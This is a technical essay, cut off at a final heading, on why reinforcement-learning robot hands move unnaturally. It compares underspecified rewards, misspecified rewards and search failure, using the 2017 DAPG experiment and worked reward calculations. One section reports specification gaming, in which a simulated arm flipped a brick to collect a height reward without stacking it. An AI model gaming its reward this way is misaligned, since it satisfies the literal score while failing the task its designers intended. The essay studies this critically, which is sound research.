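# Unnatural robot hand motion as evidence of underspecified dense rewards

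## Dense rewards for robot hands and what they leave unsaid

A dexterous robot hand has jointed fingers and can turn an object over without putting it down. Many engineers train such hands by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical score as it goes, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. The trained hand often finishes the job with movements no person would choose. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) reports early examples, including an awkward grip on a hammer.

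The motion may look unnatural because the score covered only what the hand should achieve. Many ways of moving would then earn the same score, and training would arrive at one of them more or less by accident. Alternatively, the score may have favoured the unnatural motion, or training may have stopped before finding a better one.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning methods for robot hands, 60 of which learn from a score of this kind. Training on recordings of people is growing faster and accounts for 22 of the survey's 34 papers from 2025.

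### Policy, reward and return

Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that maps the robot's observations to its next action. For a hand, the observations might be the joint angles and the object's position, and the action might be a new target angle for each joint.

At every time step the simulator computes a reward, which is a single number. The total over one attempt, or episode, is the return. Designers usually discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

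*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, averaged over starting positions and chance events.

A reward and a discount factor together rank everything the robot could do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines this ranking formally. Of two trajectories (complete records of states and actions) from the same starting state, the one with the greater return ranks higher. Two trajectories with equal returns tie, however different they look to a person watching. A designer's wish about posture or smoothness therefore affects training only if it changes the return of at least one trajectory.

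### Why designers use dense rewards

The simplest reward is sparse, meaning the policy receives it only when the task is complete. Such a reward is hard to specify incorrectly but very hard to learn from. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so to be rewarded for moving a ball to a target, the hand has to reach the ball, grasp it and carry it to the right place by luck. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried sparse rewards on four tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand. Except when turning a pen within the hand, the policies never succeeded, so they had nothing to learn from.

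A dense reward, also called a shaped reward, pays for measured progress at every step. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, give a worked example. Their simulated arm, with a three-fingered gripper, had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The reward had these parts:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gripper moves closer to the first brick | rises smoothly from 0 to 0.125 |
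| Gripper is around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick moves closer to the second brick | rises smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks are stacked | 1 |

With the stacking reward alone, the arm learned nothing. Adding a bonus for grasping let it learn to grasp, but slowly. Rewarding the approach to the brick as well made it learn to grasp much faster, but it still didn't learn to do anything beyond that. It learned the whole task only when it was also rewarded for bringing the held brick towards the second one.

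The difficulty persists in recent work. *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025) reports results for two established methods that add recorded data to reinforcement learning. Both failed with a sparse reward, but with a hand-designed dense reward they succeeded about 19% and 38% of the time.

Another way round the problem is to change where episodes begin. Popov and colleagues found that a sparse reward was enough once episodes could start anywhere along the path of an already trained controller. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) take the idea much further, starting episodes with the robot reaching for the object, touching it, holding it or close to the goal. They train on a range of assembly and placement tasks with one fixed reward, but that reward still includes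 terms for the distances from object to goal and from gripper to object. The robot had a simple gripper, and Yin and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to dexterous hands.

Most terms in a dense reward are meant to help the search. Designers choose them because a simulator can measure them easily and because they lead towards the goal. The distance from hand to object meets both criteria, but it doesn't describe a good grasp. Popov and colleagues warn that shaping typically changes the solution as well. A known exception is potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in a fixed score of the current state. The extra rewards cancel over an episode, apart from an amount that depends on the starting state, so the best policies remain the same. Any choice of movement that the sparse reward left open therefore stays open.

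In Abuelsamen's survey, almost all of 21 methods for turning an object in the hand reward progress towards the target rotation. About half penalise effort, and about half penalise dropping the object. Only three score the contact between hand and object. An effort penalty affects how the hand moves, but two postures that need the same effort receive the same penalty.

### More joints than the object needs

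A rigid object has six degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move: three directions of travel and three axes of rotation. Hands have many more. The Shadow Hand, a common research model, has 24 joints, and motors drive 20 of them independently. The Allegro, the most common hand in Abuelsamen's survey, has 16 joints.

In the simulated hand that Rajeswaran and colleagues used, the index finger has four joints, but the position of its tip takes only three numbers to describe. That leaves one extra degree of freedom, so the finger can bend through a continuous range of shapes while its tip stays still. The five fingers together have 22 joints for 15 fingertip coordinates, which leaves seven extra degrees of freedom before counting the wrist or the choice of where to touch the object. A reward that depends only on the object and the fingertip positions gives all of these shapes the same score.

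Some engineers use this slack. In *Learning Reactive Dexterous Grasping via Hierarchical Task-Space RL Planning* (2026), the policy commands only how the fingertips move through space, and the remaining joints are free to settle around the object on contact.

*Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* notes that people, too, can put the tip of the index finger in a given place with infinitely many joint configurations. The physiologist N. A. Bernstein called this motor redundancy and made it a central problem of motor control. Human hands and arms together have more than thirty degrees of freedom, yet people repeat very consistent patterns when they do the same task, according to *An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination*. If people habitually use only a small fraction of the motions that work, a motion picked without regard to those habits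 will probably look strange.

The joint count can mislead, though, because, as Abuelsamen points out, the object moves only through its contacts with the hand, and the motors cannot control all the contact forces. Fingers can push the object but not pull it, and many finger shapes that the joints allow would lose the object. Redundant joints therefore make ties in reward likely, but they don't show that any particular odd motion is part of a tie.

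### Three diagnoses of a strange success

Suppose a robot hand completes its task with an odd motion, and a more natural motion would also complete it on the same robot. The odd motion's return can be higher than, equal to, or lower than the natural motion's.

If the odd motion and the one the designer prefers have equal or nearly equal returns, the reward is underspecified. It doesn't distinguish between them, so chance in training decided which one appeared. If the odd motion has the higher return, the reward is misspecified, because it ranks the motion the designer likes less above the other. If the odd motion has the lower return, the reward ranks the two correctly, but the search failed because training got stuck before it found the better motion.

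| | Underspecified reward | Misspecified reward | Search failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training runs from other random starts | different motions, similar returns | the same oddity comes back | different motions, unequal returns |
| Better search, same reward | oddness remains, perhaps in another form | oddness remains or grows | oddness fades |
| Likely remedy | a small extra term for how the hand moves, at little cost to the task | different terms or weights | better exploration or longer training |

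*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a direct test, which is to compare the return of a trajectory that contains the unwanted behaviour with the return of the same trajectory changed as little as possible to remove it. The paper applies a cruder version of this test to nine published rewards for self-driving cars, seven of which score a drive that ends in a crash above leaving the car parked. Producing the corrected trajectory takes more work for a robot hand, because straightening one finger changes the contacts, and someone has to simulate the new motion to check that the object stays in place.

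Researchers often don't report returns, which this test needs. Of the eight driving papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only three did. The others gave measures such as collision rates, which make it hard to tell a bad reward from poor optimisation. Success rates create the same difficulty in manipulation. In one task set by Yin and colleagues, the robot has to put a drawer into a cabinet. The trained policy never grips the drawer firmly, but flips it over repeatedly and then pushes it in. It succeeds in about 90% of simulated attempts, a figure compatible with all three diagnoses.

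The line between underspecified and misspecified rewards is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Knox and colleagues describe a driving reward that measures progress but omits passenger comfort, and they expect it to produce harsh acceleration. Harsh acceleration gets the car to its destination sooner, so a reward that only leaves out comfort can end up higher for a rough ride than for a smooth one.

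Discounting has the same effect on a hand. If the reward gives 1 when a door opens and *γ* = 0.99, a violent twist that opens the door at step 100 returns about 0.37, while a gentle turn that takes until step 110 returns about 0.33. The violent motion earns more even though the reward has no term for force or speed. Leaving a property out of the reward makes motions tie only if that property has no effect on anything the reward measures.

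### When the task is not done

Strange success differs from the better-known problem of reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their lead example is the brick-stacking arm of Popov and colleagues. While developing the reward, that team measured the brick's height from the wrong point, its underside. The arm turned the brick upside down, which raised the underside and earned the grasping reward without grasping the brick.

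The post by Krakovna and colleagues gives the impression that the reward grew with height, but Krakovna corrected this in a reply to a reader, saying that the arm received a fixed amount once the brick's underside was more than 3 cm up. A fixed amount limits what flipping the brick can earn. On the reward values that Popov and colleagues published, flipping earns at most 0.25 a step, or 37.5 over a 150-step episode, while policies that stacked reliably earned more than 100. If similar values applied when the arm learned to flip, stacking would have scored far higher. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to misspecification and not to a fault in the learning algorithm, but here both contributed. The misplaced measuring point made flipping an easy source of reward, and the algorithm then failed to progress from flipping to stacking.

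Whatever the mix of causes, the bricks were not stacked, and counting completed stacks is enough to show the failure. By the same kind of count, a hand that drives in a nail with a bizarre grip is fully successful. Observers notice the problem only by watching the hand, or later, if the motion wears out a joint or fails on a real robot.

There are several positions on strange success. Rajeswaran and colleagues trace it to the difficulty of turning human intuition about a task into a mathematical reward, which is close to the view that the reward is underspecified. Krakovna and colleagues' account of gaming supports the view that the reward is misspecified. Yin and colleagues see exploration as the main bottleneck in robot learning, which supports search failure as the explanation. One could also deny that strange motion is a fault, since a robot hand is built differently from a human one,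 and Krakovna and colleagues themselves say there is no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones. Experiments could address part of the disagreement by testing whether a natural motion would have earned the same return and whether the oddness survives better training. The rest is about whether the oddness harms anything a designer cares about and, if it does, where the missing preferences should come from, especially for tasks that no person can demonstrate.

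## The 2017 experiment that set shaped rewards against human demonstrations

The awkward hammer grip comes from an experiment in which Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a simulated hand on four tasks in two ways. Some policies learned by trial and error from shaped rewards. Others started from 25 demonstrations per task and then learned from much simpler rewards. Both methods produced policies that completed the tasks, but the ones trained on shaped rewards moved strangely, and the researchers found the others much more humanlike. They posted the work in 2017 and presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2018.

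### The hand and the tasks

The hand is a simulated copy of Adroit, a physical robot hand with five fingers and 24 joints, including two in the wrist. Every joint has its own motor and angle sensor. At each step, the policy receives the joint angles and the positions of the object and the target, and it sets a desired angle for every joint. The simulator could have provided touch sensing, but the team left it out for simplicity.

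The four tasks were:

- **Relocation:** pick up a ball from a table and hold it within 5 cm of a target in the air.
- **Pen:** turn a pen within the hand until it lines up with a target. The base of the hand stays still, and most actions make the hand drop the pen.
- **Door:** undo a latch and swing the door open. The latch is stiff and pulls itself shut.
- **Hammer:** pick up a hammer and drive a nail all the way into a board, against friction of up to 15 newtons.

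The ball, door, nail and targets change position between episodes, so a policy can't succeed by memorising a single movement. In the relocation task, the hand is also attached to a movable arm. The Farama Foundation's *Adroit Relocate*, which documents the public version of the task, lists six controls for the arm and 24 for the hand.

### What the rewards paid for

In their supplementary notes, Rajeswaran and colleagues give a simple and a shaped reward for each task. The shaped reward is the simple one plus some extra terms:

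| Task | Simple reward, per step | Extra terms in the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 10 if the ball is within 10 cm of the target, and 20 more within 5 cm | penalty for distance from palm to ball; once the ball is 4 cm up, a bonus of 1 minus penalties for the palm's and ball's distances from the target |
| Pen | 50 if the pen is in place and within about 18 degrees of the target direction | penalty for being out of place; credit for lining up; penalty of 5 if the pen falls |
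| Door | up to 20, in three stages as the door opens; small penalty for the angle still to go | penalty for distance from palm to handle |
| Hammer | 75 if the nail is within 10 cm of its final position, and 25 more within 2 cm; penalty for the distance still to go | penalty for distance from palm to nail; penalty for joint speed; bonus of 2 for lifting the hammer |

The researchers call the simple rewards sparse, although two of them include a penalty that shrinks as the door opens or the nail goes in. That penalty doesn't help an untrained hand, because it stays the same until the hand first moves the door or the nail.

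No reward term scores finger posture or how the hand holds an object. Any term for the hand's position uses only the palm. The door reward also has no term for the latch, so the policy has to discover by trial and error that the latch must turn before the door can open.

Once the nail is in, the hammer reward is about 100 per step, and holding the palm 10 cm closer to the nail adds only 0.01. If gripping the hammer near its head brings the palm closer, that grip scores higher, but only by one part in ten thousand. Timing matters far more, since a grip that drives the nail in one step sooner can gain up to 100 before discounting. Two equally fast grips therefore score almost the same, while a slightly faster grip could easily outscore a more natural one. The formulas alone don't show which of these happened.

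### Training from scratch

The main learning algorithm was natural policy gradient. For each joint, the policy outputs an average target angle and a spread around it, then randomly samples the command from that distribution. After each batch of 200 attempts, the algorithm makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. It is called "natural" because it limits each update by how much the policy's behaviour changes, rather than by how much the network's parameters change.

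With the simple rewards, only the pen policy learned anything, because the pen starts in the hand and a random movement sometimes lines it up. Even so, it needed 2,900 batches, equivalent to 322 hours of practice on a robot.

Whether the shaped rewards worked depended on the learning algorithm. Natural policy gradient reached a high success rate on all four tasks with them, but DDPG did not learn any of the tasks with either reward, although Rajeswaran and colleagues spent considerable effort tuning it. DDPG learns from stored past attempts as well as new ones and is known to be sensitive to its settings.

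### The odd motions

The researchers published four still images of policies trained on shaped rewards, along with a video. The images show:

- a finger held in what the caption calls a "socially unacceptable" position while the hand picks up the ball
- two unnatural grips on the hammer
- an unnatural use of the wrist to undo the door latch.

They describe the behaviour more generally as noisy and erratic, and add that unnatural motion was common in other reinforcement learning results of the time.

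Two of the four images come from the hammer task, the only one whose reward penalised joint speed. The odd grips appeared despite this penalty, which is no greater for a hand that holds a hammer badly but steadily than for one that holds it well. None of the images comes from the pen task.

### Adding demonstrations

The team's alternative was demonstration augmented policy gradient, or DAPG. A person recorded demonstrations by steering the simulated hand through the task while wearing a virtual-reality headset, a glove that measured finger movements and a tracker for hand position. The researchers collected 25 successful demonstrations per task. They added a little random noise to the motor commands so that the recordings would include small errors and their corrections.

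DAPG uses the demonstrations twice, first for behaviour cloning, which adjusts the policy until the demonstrated actions become the likely ones in the situations where they occurred. The cloned policies usually failed at the tasks. For instance, they could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. A cloned policy soon makes a small error and reaches a situation that no demonstration covers. But it's a much better starting point than random movement, because a hand that already picks up the hammer will sometimes hit the nail by chance, and even a simple reward can then reinforce that success.

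The second use comes during reinforcement learning, when DAPG adds a term to the policy gradient:

*g* = Σ<sub>own</sub> ∇log *π*(*a*|*s*) *A*(*s*, *a*) + Σ<sub>demo</sub> ∇log *π*(*a*|*s*) *w*

Here ∇log *π*(*a*|*s*) is the change to the network that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. The first sum covers the policy's own attempts. It weights each action by its advantage *A*, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that situation. The second sum covers the demonstrations. The researchers couldn't calculate an advantage for demonstrated actions without running extra attempts, so they used an approximate weight:

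*w* = *λ*₀ *λ*₁ᵏ max *A*

In this formula, max *A* is the largest advantage in the policy's latest batch, *k* is the number of batches so far, *λ*₀ is 0.1 and *λ*₁ is 0.95. Early in training, the demonstrated actions are probably at least as good as anything the policy does. Later the policy catches up, and copying the demonstrations could hold it back. The factor *λ*₁ᵏ halves about every 14 batches and falls to roughly 0.07 by batch 52, so late in training the updates come almost entirely from the task reward.

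### Faster learning

DAPG learned all four tasks with the simple rewards. The table gives the number of batches each method needed, with the equivalent hours of robot practice in brackets:

| Task | DAPG, simple reward | From scratch, shaped reward | From scratch, simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 52 (5.77) | 880 (98) | never learned |
| Hammer | 55 (6.1) | 448 (50) | never learned |
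| Door | 42 (4.67) | 146 (16.2) | never learned |
| Pen | 30 (3.33) | 864 (96) | 2,900 (322) |

DAPG was about 29 times faster than shaped rewards on the pen, 17 times on relocation, 8 times on the hammer and 3.5 times on the door. The paper's text overstates the relocation speed-up as almost 30 times, which is close to the pen's figure, and its conclusion puts training at under five hours, although two of the tasks took longer. Rajeswaran and colleagues measure training time to a 95% success rate in one version of the paper and 90% in the conference version, but report identical figures in both, so it is uncertain which threshold applies.

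The hours count only the 200 two-second attempts in each batch. They leave out the time people spent giving demonstrations.

Most of the benefit came from cloning the demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning. Even without the added term, ordinary reinforcement learning was far quicker from that starting point than from scratch. The added term sped up training further on the tasks with several stages but made little difference on the pen task. The researchers also tried DDPGfD, a version of DDPG that mixes demonstrations into its stored data. It had barely begun to improve on any task by the time DAPG had finished.

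### Heavier and larger balls

The researchers also trained each relocation policy on a ball of one mass and size, then tested it on balls whose mass varied by a factor of about seven and whose size varied by a factor of 2.5. The policy trained on the shaped reward did well with balls similar to the original and poorly with the rest. The DAPG policy succeeded over a much larger part of the range.

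In a second test, the training itself included the whole range of balls. Reinforcement learning from scratch failed to learn within about the time it had needed for a single ball. DAPG did learn, and its policy was more robust than before.

Rajeswaran and colleagues think the likely reason is that human strategies are inherently robust and that the policy learns this robustness from the demonstrations. But they ran the test on only one of the four tasks, and the shaped-reward policy had also trained about 17 times longer with its one ball, which could have made it more specialised to that ball.

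The robustness also had limits. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022), a DAPG policy trained on the original glove demonstrations succeeded more than 95% of the time when the ball started within the 30 cm wide strip of table used in training, but only 69% when the strip was widened to 50 cm.

### The researchers' explanation

Rajeswaran and colleagues blame both the poor robustness and the odd motion on the difficulty of turning human intuition into a reward. A shaped reward captures only the parts of that intuition that someone managed to write down, while a demonstration shows the rest, including qualities that people expect without stating them.

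This explanation of the results is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The researchers scored each policy by its success rate over 100 attempts and didn't compare the returns of odd and natural motions under the same shaped reward, so it's unclear whether a natural grip would have received as much reward as the odd one.

The DAPG project published its demonstrations and trained policies in *hand_dapg*, so someone could still replay the human recordings and score them with the shaped rewards. The scores would need careful interpretation, because a person steering a simulated hand through a glove may move slowly, and a slow success scores lower than a fast one, however natural the grip.

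### What the comparison leaves open

The main difficulty is that the two sets of policies differ in both reward and demonstrations:

| | No demonstrations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple reward** | failed on three tasks, slow on the pen | learned, with human-like motion |
| **Shaped reward** | learned, with odd motion | not reported |

The claim about natural motion is based on comparing the bottom left of this table with the top right. The difference may be due to the demonstrations or to the removal of the shaping terms, some of which could have encouraged odd motion. Training with both a shaped reward and demonstrations would help separate these explanations. The shaping terms would be unlikely to be the main problem if the motion came out natural, but the most likely cause if it came out odd.

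The pen task partly avoids this problem, because the hand learned it without demonstrations under either reward. Comparing the motion of the two policies would show what the shaping terms do by themselves, but the researchers report only how long each took to learn.

Demonstrations also give the policy a better starting point, pull it towards human actions for a while, and shorten training. The version with cloning but without the added term could have helped to separate these effects, but the team plotted only its success rate and did not describe how the hand moved.

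The 25 pen demonstrations came from another policy, which the team had trained for many batches on a well-shaped reward, because people found it very hard to turn the pen in virtual reality without a sense of touch. The largest speed-up in the table therefore came from copying a trained policy, and the 3.33 hours exclude that policy's training time. The pen results show that demonstrations speed up learning, but they can't show that a person's style carries over. The team's later summary, Robohub's *Dexterous manipulation with reinforcement learning* (2018), wrongly states that every task used 25 human demonstrations.

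The researchers did not measure naturalness, which they considered hard to quantify. They judged it themselves from the images and the video. They could have asked other people, as *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) did. In that study, 116 people watched pairs of videos of a robot trained with and without a reward for imitating human motion. For a hand clap, 94% found the imitating robot more natural. When the robot started far from the recorded movement and its motion became jerky, the figure fell to 79%. Similar ratings would have shown how large the difference was in each of the four tasks, and whether people outside the team saw it.

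Some of the unnatural motion may come from the simulator. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) reports that several other learning methods earned high returns on public versions of the door and hammer tasks by using unrealistic actions that exploit simulator bugs. In these tasks the policy commands absolute joint angles, so it can command a finger to move from one extreme to the other in a single step, and even very coarse commands can succeed. The 2024 study switched to commands that adjust the current position. Both sets of policies in the 2017 experiment commanded joint positions in the same simulator, so these factors alone can't explain the difference between them. They could explain why violent motions worked at all, and demonstrations may have kept the search away from those motions.

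### Later experiments with the same method

A follow-up on real hands comes closer to separating the two changes. In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained a three-fingered claw to turn a valve and flip a box, using one reward for each task that depended only on the angle of the valve or box. For the demonstrations, a person moved the claw's fingers through the task by hand 20 times.

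With demonstrations, training time fell from 7.4 to 3.0 hours for the valve and from 4.1 to 1.5 hours for the box. Zhu and colleagues also found the motion gentler and easier for people to understand, though they again judged this from video. Since the reward stayed the same, the change in motion must have come from the demonstrations or from their effect on the search. The valve policy trained with demonstrations was more robust to new starting positions than one trained from scratch, but less robust to random noise in its sensors and commands.

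*From One Hand to Multiple Hands* (2022) extends the comparison to four simulated robot hands, using 50 demonstrations per task. DAPG did better than plain reinforcement learning for most hands and tasks. According to the paper, the demonstrations also made the behaviour safer and more human-like. Both methods struggled to move a mustard bottle with the Adroit or Allegro hand.

Demonstrations haven't always removed the need for shaping. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion*, DAPG relied on a hand-designed dense reward. The paper suggests this is because policy gradient methods generally do poorly with sparse rewards.

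The original tasks are still in use. For example, the benchmarks in *V-Simba* (2026) include sparse-reward versions of the door, hammer and pen tasks. But the usual way to train a hand has changed. In Abuelsamen's survey, only four papers use DAPG, while 49 use PPO, a later policy gradient algorithm, mostly in simulators that run thousands of hands at once. The median is 8,192 simulated hands among papers that give a number. At that scale, the 98 hours of practice for relocation would take about 43 seconds of simulated time, so saving practice is a much weaker reason to collect demonstrations than it was in 2017.

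## The case that the reward is underspecified

Rajeswaran and colleagues thought their shaped rewards left out part of what people want from a robot hand. This explains the odd grips only if policies with nearly the best return move in very different ways, and training doesn't reliably produce the ones a person would choose. In that case, an odd motion needs no special cause, and a small extra reward for moving naturally should be enough to remove it.

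### The set of nearly best policies

Let *J*(*π*) be the expected return of a policy *π*, and let *J*<sub>max</sub> be the highest expected return that any policy can reach. The *ε*-optimal set contains every policy that falls short of the best by no more than *ε*:

Π<sub>ε</sub> = {*π* : *J*(*π*) ≥ *J*<sub>max</sub> − *ε*}

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) defines a set of this kind for programs that label data, such as image classifiers, where *ε* limits the error. For a policy, *ε* is how much lost return the designer is willing to ignore. At *ε* = 0 the set contains only exact ties, and it grows as *ε* grows.

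Now take some quantity *C* that the reward doesn't mention. It could be joint wear, the peak force on the object, or how plausible the posture looks to human raters. Its spread across the set is the gap between the highest and lowest values:

*S*<sub>C</sub>(*ε*) = max *C*(*π*) − min *C*(*π*), for *π* in Π<sub>ε</sub>

The reward is underspecified with respect to *C* if this spread is large while *ε* is small. The designer has to decide what counts as large and small, based on how much a worn joint or a dropped object matters. The definition applies to one quantity at a time, so a reward can leave finger posture largely unconstrained and still tightly constrain the ball's final position.

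Some researchers measure closeness to the best policy by a ratio. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) counts a policy as near-optimal if its value is at least *α* times the best value, then searches for near-optimal policies that differ from one another as much as possible. A lower *α* admits more policies and so allows more variety, as *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) points out. But ratios are awkward for shaped rewards, because adding a constant to the reward changes them. Suppose two policies have returns of 100 and 90, a ratio of 0.9. Adding 1 to the reward at each of 200 steps raises the returns to 300 and 290 and the ratio to 0.97, even though the policies are the same and their returns still differ by 10.

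A designer could adapt the same kind of search to measure the spread for a hand. They would train one policy for return alone, then another to minimise wear while keeping its return within *ε* of the first policy's. If the second policy caused much less wear, much of the first policy's wear was unnecessary for a similar return. The search might miss even gentler policies, so the difference in wear would be a lower bound on the spread.

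### Arbitrary choices in machine learning

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made the general argument for predictive models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. If the pipeline selects only for this performance, it returns an arbitrary one of them, even when another behaves exactly as its designers want.

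To test for this, they trained the same system several times, changing only details that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. They then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary evaluation misses. Predictors with equal scores on the ordinary evaluation behaved differently on the stress tests in every application they tried, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They also found signs that a pipeline could favour the desired behaviour without scoring worse on the ordinary evaluation.

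The robot hand case is closely parallel, with return in place of ordinary performance and a measurement of wear or posture as the stress test. But the prediction failures often show up only on new kinds of data, while anyone watching the simulator can see a strange grip during training.

D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from structural failure, in which a predictor must have the defect to score best. Their example is a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a program that ignored them would have scored worse. A misspecified reward likewise gives its highest score to behavior with the defect. D'Amour and colleagues tell the two failures apart by checking whether the defect recurs in every training run.

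Variation between runs is good evidence of underspecification when the returns are equal, but a lack of variation is weak evidence against it, because training can produce the same arbitrary result each time. Lee and colleagues note that standard training favours the most salient features of the data, even when researchers train a group of models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore distinguishes all the near-best models from the "empirical Rashomon set", those that a particular training procedure reaches. (The Rashomon effect occurs when many different models fit the same data about equally well.) A hand might twist the same finger on every run because the algorithm always starts in the same region, even though a straight finger would have scored just as well. Comparing the returns of the two motions, as Knox and colleagues proposed for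 driving, avoids this problem.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) use "Rashomon effect" for policies that take the same action in every state and differ only in their internal workings. The argument about robot hands concerns policies that have similar returns but visibly act differently, which Gross and colleagues treat as a separate and already well-known phenomenon.

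Once several alternatives are available, a little extra information can be enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues describe a classifier that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand. It could be recognising the animals or the backgrounds, and more pictures of the same kind would never show which, but one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would. Their method trains several classifiers that disagree on new pictures, then uses a few labels to choose between them. In their hardest tests, it did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. A designer with several equally successful hand policies would be in a similar position, and might need only a brief look at each to choose one.

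### Two postures with one score

The relocation task, in which the hand carries a ball to a target in the air, allows an exact calculation. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation of the public version, the dense reward at each step is:

*r* = −0.1 *d*(palm, ball) + *L* [1 − 0.5 *d*(palm, target) − 0.5 *d*(ball, target)] + 10 *B*₁ + 20 *B*₂

Here *d* is a distance in metres. *L* is 1 when the ball is more than 4 cm up and 0 otherwise. *B*₁ is 1 when the ball is within 10 cm of the target, and *B*₂ is 1 when it is within 5 cm. Assuming the two bonuses add up, as in the original task, a ball within 5 cm of the target earns 30 a step.

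Eight of the 30 joints are in the arm and wrist and set the position of the palm. The other 22 are in the fingers and can affect the reward only by moving the ball or disturbing the palm.

Suppose the thumb and two fingers carry the ball while the ring finger touches nothing. The ring finger could curl in beside the others or point straight out. If the palm and ball follow the same path in both cases, every distance in the formula is the same at every step, so the returns are identical, whatever the discount factor.

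The table shows how this compares with other changes to the motion. It assumes an attempt of 200 steps, in which the ball reaches the target at step 100 and stays there, for an undiscounted return of about 3,100. (The documentation gives the default length as 200 steps in one place and 50 in another.)

| Change to the motion | Change in return |
|---|---|
| Ring finger points straight out instead of curling in | 0 |
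| Palm stays 1 mm further from the ball and target throughout | −0.12 at most |
| After arrival, the hand shakes the ball about, on average 4 cm from the target but never more than 5 cm | −4 at most |
| Ball arrives 10 steps earlier | about +300 |

The 1 mm row covers the case where a straight finger slightly upsets the hand's balance, and even there the two postures earn nearly the same return. A steady hand and a shaking one also earn nearly the same return, because any position within 5 cm of the target earns both bonuses and the distance penalties are small. With *ε* = 5, less than 0.2% of the return, the *ε*-optimal set includes both curled and straight fingers, and both steady and shaky hands. That fits the noisy motion and the rude finger position that Rajeswaran and colleagues saw, although they did not report whether that finger was idle.

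The reward doesn't specify a position for the ring finger, so incidental details of training determine it. In the public version of the task, a command of zero sends a joint to the middle of its range. An untrained network usually gives commands near zero, so the fingers start out half-bent. By chance, the ring finger will be slightly straighter than usual in some of the better attempts, so the next update straightens it a little, and nothing in the reward counteracts this. Because one network controls all the joints, changes that improve the grip can also move the idle finger.

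A small penalty for wear breaks the tie. Suppose that holding the ring finger straight causes 2 units of wear per step, curling it causes 1 unit, and the designer subtracts 0.01 from the reward for each unit. Over 200 steps, the penalty totals 4 for the straight finger and 2 for the curled finger. Curling the finger now gives the higher return, and the penalty reduces that return by less than 0.1%.

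Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use a related idea of underspecification for robots that learn a reward from people, where the reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance between a coffee mug and a person. A feature is underspecified if it matters to the task but the teacher paid it too little attention for the robot to learn its weight. The robot treats that weight as unknown, but assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero.

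A hand-written reward cannot show whether the designer cares about the features it omits. The relocation reward gives zero weight to both finger posture and the colour of the ball, though its designer may care a good deal about posture and not at all about colour.

### Where the same reward favours haste

The last row of the table is a different case, in which the reward favors speed. A ball at the target earns about 31 a step, while a lifted ball 20 cm away earns about 0.8, so arriving one step sooner adds roughly 30 to the return. If an attempt lasts two seconds, as in the 2017 experiment, ten steps are a tenth of a second, and arriving that much sooner raises the return by about 10%. Discounting increases this advantage. With *γ* = 0.99, arriving ten steps sooner raises the value of the goal bonuses by about 17%.

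If a violent snatch brings the ball to the target a tenth of a second sooner than a gentle reach would, the snatch scores much higher under the reward. If the designer would gladly accept the delay for a gentler motion, the reward is misspecified about force. The same formula is underspecified about an idle finger, so asking which label fits the reward as a whole makes little sense.

At 0.01 per unit, the wear penalty is too small to correct the preference for haste. A gentle reach that loses 300 in reward would have to save 30,000 units of wear to make up for it. If it saved 400 units, the penalty would have to be 0.75 per unit, 75 times larger. A hand that wears its joints by 1 unit a step would then lose nearly everything it earns for lifting the ball before it reaches the target. Early in training, before finding the large bonuses, the hand might learn to keep still.

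Removing the shaping terms wouldn't help either, because the goal bonuses create the incentive. The public version also has a sparse reward, which gives 10 for each step of success and −0.1 for every other step. With this reward too, reaching the goal ten steps sooner raises the return by about 10%.

In the 2017 comparison, the simple relocation reward had the same goal bonuses as the shaped one, so the policies that learned from demonstrations had much the same incentive to hurry. Rajeswaran and colleagues still found these policies' motion natural. The incentive to hurry therefore can't by itself explain the contrast with the policies trained from scratch, though those had about 17 times as many batches in which to respond to it.

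### How small changes switch the best policy

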